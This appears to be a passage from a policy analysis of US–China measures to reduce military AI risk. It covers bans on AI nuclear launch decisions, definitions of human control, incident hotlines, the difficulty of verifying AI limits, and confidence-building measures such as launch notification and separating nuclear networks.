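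Jiang proposes red lines that would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The ban on launch decisions mostly repeats the Lima statement, although an explicit prohibition would be harder to reinterpret than the phrase "human control". The ban on autonomous attacks overlaps with Sisson's proposal and has the same problems.

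The infrastructure protections are the most ambitious part, and probably the least likely to hold in a war. The United States says Chinese state hackers are already inside American power and water networks, which Beijing denies. Military-civil fusion adds another difficulty, because a Chinese data centre that serves banks may also rent computing time to the PLA. American commanders would be reluctant to spare a data centre that the PLA was using to target their ships.

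**A shared definition of human control.** Jiang worries that China and the United States could use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Arguably, they already have. Saalman finds China's definition of "human control" unclear, and American scholars still disagree about what makes control meaningful.

A good definition of human control could help with both false information and compressed time. It might require that an officer can see the original sensor data as well as the software's summary, has a minimum time to consider it, and can refuse without permission. Approval by an officer who has only 30 seconds to respond to what is on the screen would then not qualify. Militaries might resist a minimum time for conventional strikes, because speed is a large part of AI's appeal there. Outsiders could not watch Chinese or American officers at work, but the two sides could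 at least compare training manuals and procedures, which are easier to discuss than code.

Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to explain that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang fears that automated cyber defences could escalate a conflict before people could intervene, because one side's automatic response would look like an attack to the other. The hotline is the closest of the four proposals to becoming policy, since Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel soon afterwards, although theirs is general rather than military.

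Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines with China work. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military line. Freeman thinks the cause is structural, because nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response. That "may take days if not longer", she says, while a missile takes half an hour at most to arrive.

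Freeman's objection is strong, but it applies more to conversations than to messages. Beijing had little to gain from discussing the balloon, whereas a government whose software has just accidentally attacked a nuclear power badly wants to be heard. China could benefit from reading an American message without answering it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to exchange written notifications, and a similar system could use forms that both sides had agreed on in advance. Such a system would help less with Chinese accidents, because someone in the PLA would still need permission to send the form.

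The recipient also has to believe the message. Suppose Beijing thinks a cyberattack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Washington says it was an accident. If a government would send that message after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, the message raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If Washington also supplied technical records that it would share after 90% of accidents but could fake after only 5% of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hotline is much more useful if both sides have agreed beforehand what evidence to send. Cyber units would strongly oppose this, since the records could reveal how their software works.

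### Why verification is so hard

Arms control has usually depended on counting things. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. American and Soviet experts could agree on the reading.

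Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Researchers are trying to use a model's internal calculations to predict its behavior, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince a suspicious government. Even a perfect test would apply only to the program that the inspectors saw, and technicians could replace that program an hour after the inspectors left.

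Military-civil fusion makes limits on military AI harder to verify because it spreads the relevant work across the civilian economy. CSET counted 1,560 organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts over two years, including software companies and civilian universities. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. If ten of those organisations were breaking a rule and inspectors visited 18 at random, they would have about an 11% chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and would then still have to find the program. Verification is harder still when contractors adapt open-weight models, because a military server may run the same model as a hospital.

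China would also have good reasons not to declare its suppliers. A list of companies that sell AI to the PLA would help the American officials who write export blacklists. Chinese diplomats already argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Private firms lead AI development in the United States too, and they would be just as unwilling to let Chinese inspectors examine their models.

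Inspectors can count large data centres and, with more difficulty, the chips inside them. Such counts might support a future agreement on training the most advanced models, but they would do little to verify limits on AI in nuclear command, where the software could run on a handful of older chips.

The main obstacle to verifying AI in nuclear command is access, rather than military-civil fusion. The obvious place to check is the command post, not the supplier, and no nuclear power would let a rival's experts examine the computers it uses to order a launch. That obstacle would remain even if a state arms maker, rather than a commercial firm, had written all the code. Fusion matters more for broader agreements on military AI, where a treaty would have to distinguish forbidden military software from ordinary commercial products.

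### Measures that need no verification

Lonergan sees the new US–China channels as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate but do not limit what either side can build. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and see such measures as more realistic for now. The best measures either reveal any cheating automatically or help the country that adopts them even if its rival cheats.

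Governments can agree to notify each other before they launch missiles, and radars and satellites would soon expose a government that broke such a promise. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile launches, and China and Russia have had a similar agreement since 2009. China and the United States do not have one, although Beijing gave Washington some warning of its Pacific test in September 2024. Notification would reduce the danger that warning software, or the officers reading its output, would mistake a test for an attack, but it would not help with false alarms that occur when nothing has been launched.

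Unilateral statements are even easier to make. China could promise that humans will control both the assessment of a suspected attack and the decision to retaliate, and the United States could repeat its 2022 promise. Neither government would have much reason to believe the other, but officers and engineers in either country who object to a dangerous system could cite the promise as official policy.

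Separating nuclear networks from commercial ones would probably do the most to reduce the risk. A faulty commercial update or an attack on a civilian data centre would be less likely to cut Chinese leaders off from their missiles. China would benefit even if the United States doubted that the separation was real or did not separate its own networks. The United States would likewise benefit from separating its networks, regardless of China's response.

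However, separating nuclear networks from civilian ones is expensive and may leave a country with fewer backup routes for its orders. Beijing may also value the ambiguity of shared networks. If China announced that its commercial data centres had no nuclear role, an adversary could attack them with less risk of nuclear escalation. The announcement would lower the risk of nuclear war but put the civilians who rely on those centres in more danger. China could avoid part of this problem by separating the networks without announcing it, but American planners would still have to guess which ones had a nuclear role.

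Countries can take some of the most useful measures on their own, without diplomacy. For example, the Pentagon could require every intelligence report to show which claims came from software, so that reviewers would know which ones to check first.
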